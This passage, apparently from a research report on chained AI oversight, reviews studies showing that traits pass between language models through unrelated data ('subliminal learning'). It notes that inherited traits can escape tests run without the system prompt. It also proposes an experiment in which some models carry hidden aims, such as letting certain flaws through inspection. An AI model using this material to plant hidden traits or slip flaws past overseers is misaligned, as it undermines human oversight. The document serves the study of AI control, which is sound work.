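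### Traits that pass through training data

An overseer might also pass its own flaws to the system it trains, which would then carry them into the next step. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that this can happen even if the training data has nothing to do with the flaw, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes the method. Researchers give a teacher model a trait, such as a love of cats, and collect its responses to unrelated requests. They then train a student model on these responses, and the student acquires the trait.

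In the best-known version, the responses are sequences of numbers, and a filter removes everything else. Cloud and colleagues attribute the effect to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. They therefore respond to training in matching ways, so learning to imitate the teacher's numbers also moves the student towards the teacher's other traits. A student can pick up more than a favourite animal. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student partly learned a mathematical function that researchers had taught its teacher. The student's outputs explained 38% of the variation in the function, compared with 92% for the teacher's.

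The main condition for transfer is that teacher and student come from the same base model. *Beyond Owls* notes that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found exceptions to this condition. They trained thousands of small students on teachers' number sequences and counted a transfer as clear if a student's preference was stronger than that of every student in a comparison group whose teachers lacked the preference.

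| Teacher and student | Students with a clear transfer | Median increase among them |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same initial weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different initial weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

The table gives the increase in the probability that the student names the teacher's favourite animal. Preferences did transfer between unrelated models through numbers, but only weakly. Tang and colleagues cite two other studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, even after filtering. An overseer's feedback is usually text, so using a different base model might offer less protection than the table suggests.

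In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) came closest to testing whether models pass a trait along a chain. They trained a copy of Qwen2.5 7B to prefer owls, had it generate number sequences, and trained a fresh copy of the original model on them. That copy generated the numbers used to train the next, and so on for ten generations. Across three such chains, the models trained to prefer owls mentioned them in every answer about animals. The average share of answers mentioning owls fell to 55.6% in the first generation and 21.1% in the tenth. The untrained model never mentioned owls in 300 answers.

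After the first generation, the preference for owls weakened by roughly a tenth per generation. A flaw inherited this way would therefore shrink along the chain instead of building up. But a preference for owls does not lead a model to spread it. If a flaw led an overseer to approve systems that share it, inspection could stop the flaw from fading.

An overseer could also miss an inherited trait if it tested behaviour only without the model's default system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of a conversation. When Vo and colleagues removed this prompt, the tenth-generation models stopped mentioning owls, but their activations were still shifted in the direction associated with the trait on every question. Adding the shift from one of these models to the untrained model's activations made the untrained model mention owls.

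These lineages differ from an oversight chain because every generation started from the same base model, so none was more capable than its teacher. The team also chose two of the three original teachers because most of their output would pass the filter. Another teacher answered mostly in words, which left little data for its student, and the trait died out. In an oversight chain, traits can pass on this way only if the overseer's output helps to train the next system. An overseer that only reports flaws to people would not pass on its traits this way.

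### How to test dependence between steps

No published study appears to have measured the correlation between the outcomes of successive oversight steps. Vo and colleagues followed a trait from one model to the next, but no model inspected another. The studies of judges compare verdicts on the same item, whereas successive steps involve different overseers and different systems. Developers would also need a way to use such correlations. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that existing oversight methods do not satisfactorily handle correlated uncertainty when they combine many partial estimates, such as estimates of whether the next agent will answer honestly.

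Engels and colleagues' Backdoor Code game could provide the basis for a direct test. In a chain where A oversees B and B oversees C, researchers could proceed as follows:

1. Train many versions of B and C with different data and random seeds, and give some of them a hidden aim, such as letting a certain type of flaw through. The researchers then know which versions are trustworthy.
2. Have A inspect each version of B, retrain those it catches, and promote those that pass.
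3. Have each promoted B inspect a randomly chosen C under the same rules. A step succeeds if the system it promotes is in fact trustworthy.
4. Separately, have versions of B that never had a hidden aim, and that A never inspected or retrained, oversee the same versions of C. This gives the success rate that the chain formula would use.

The important comparison is between the success rate in step 4 and the second step's success rate in chains where the first succeeded. Suppose the first step succeeds in 320 of 400 chains, and the second succeeds in 240 of those 320, or 75%. If each step succeeds 80% of the time in the separate games, multiplying those rates gives a predicted success rate of 64% for the whole chain, but only 60% of chains succeed. Chains could also succeed more often than predicted, for example if the systems that A approves tend to be better overseers than average.

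Varying how the overseers are trained would help identify why failures cluster. If the second step does better when an unrelated overseer of similar skill trains B, B was probably inheriting flaws from A. If failures cluster even when the overseers are trained separately, the cause is more likely to be a weakness that all the models share, or a type of flaw that is hard for any of them to find. Assigning the types of flaw at random in each step would help distinguish these two explanations. The test should also include at least three steps, because a flaw that builds up would make the success rate keep falling from step to step. Correlations between pairs of steps would also not be enough to determine how often the whole chain succeeds.

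The test would need many separately trained models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the second step's success rate from 80% to 70%, researchers would need about 300 chains that had passed the first step and 300 separate comparisons. For a fall to 75%, they would need about 1,100 of each. Playing more games between the same B and C would not reduce these numbers much, because every game would involve the same two sets of flaws. Tang and colleagues could train thousands of students because most of their models had only 160 million parameters, but models that small probably can't inspect code. Researchers could save money by fine-tuning a few mid-sized models in many different ways, but models fine-tuned from the same base would share its flaws, so the results might overstate the dependence in a chain of unrelated models.
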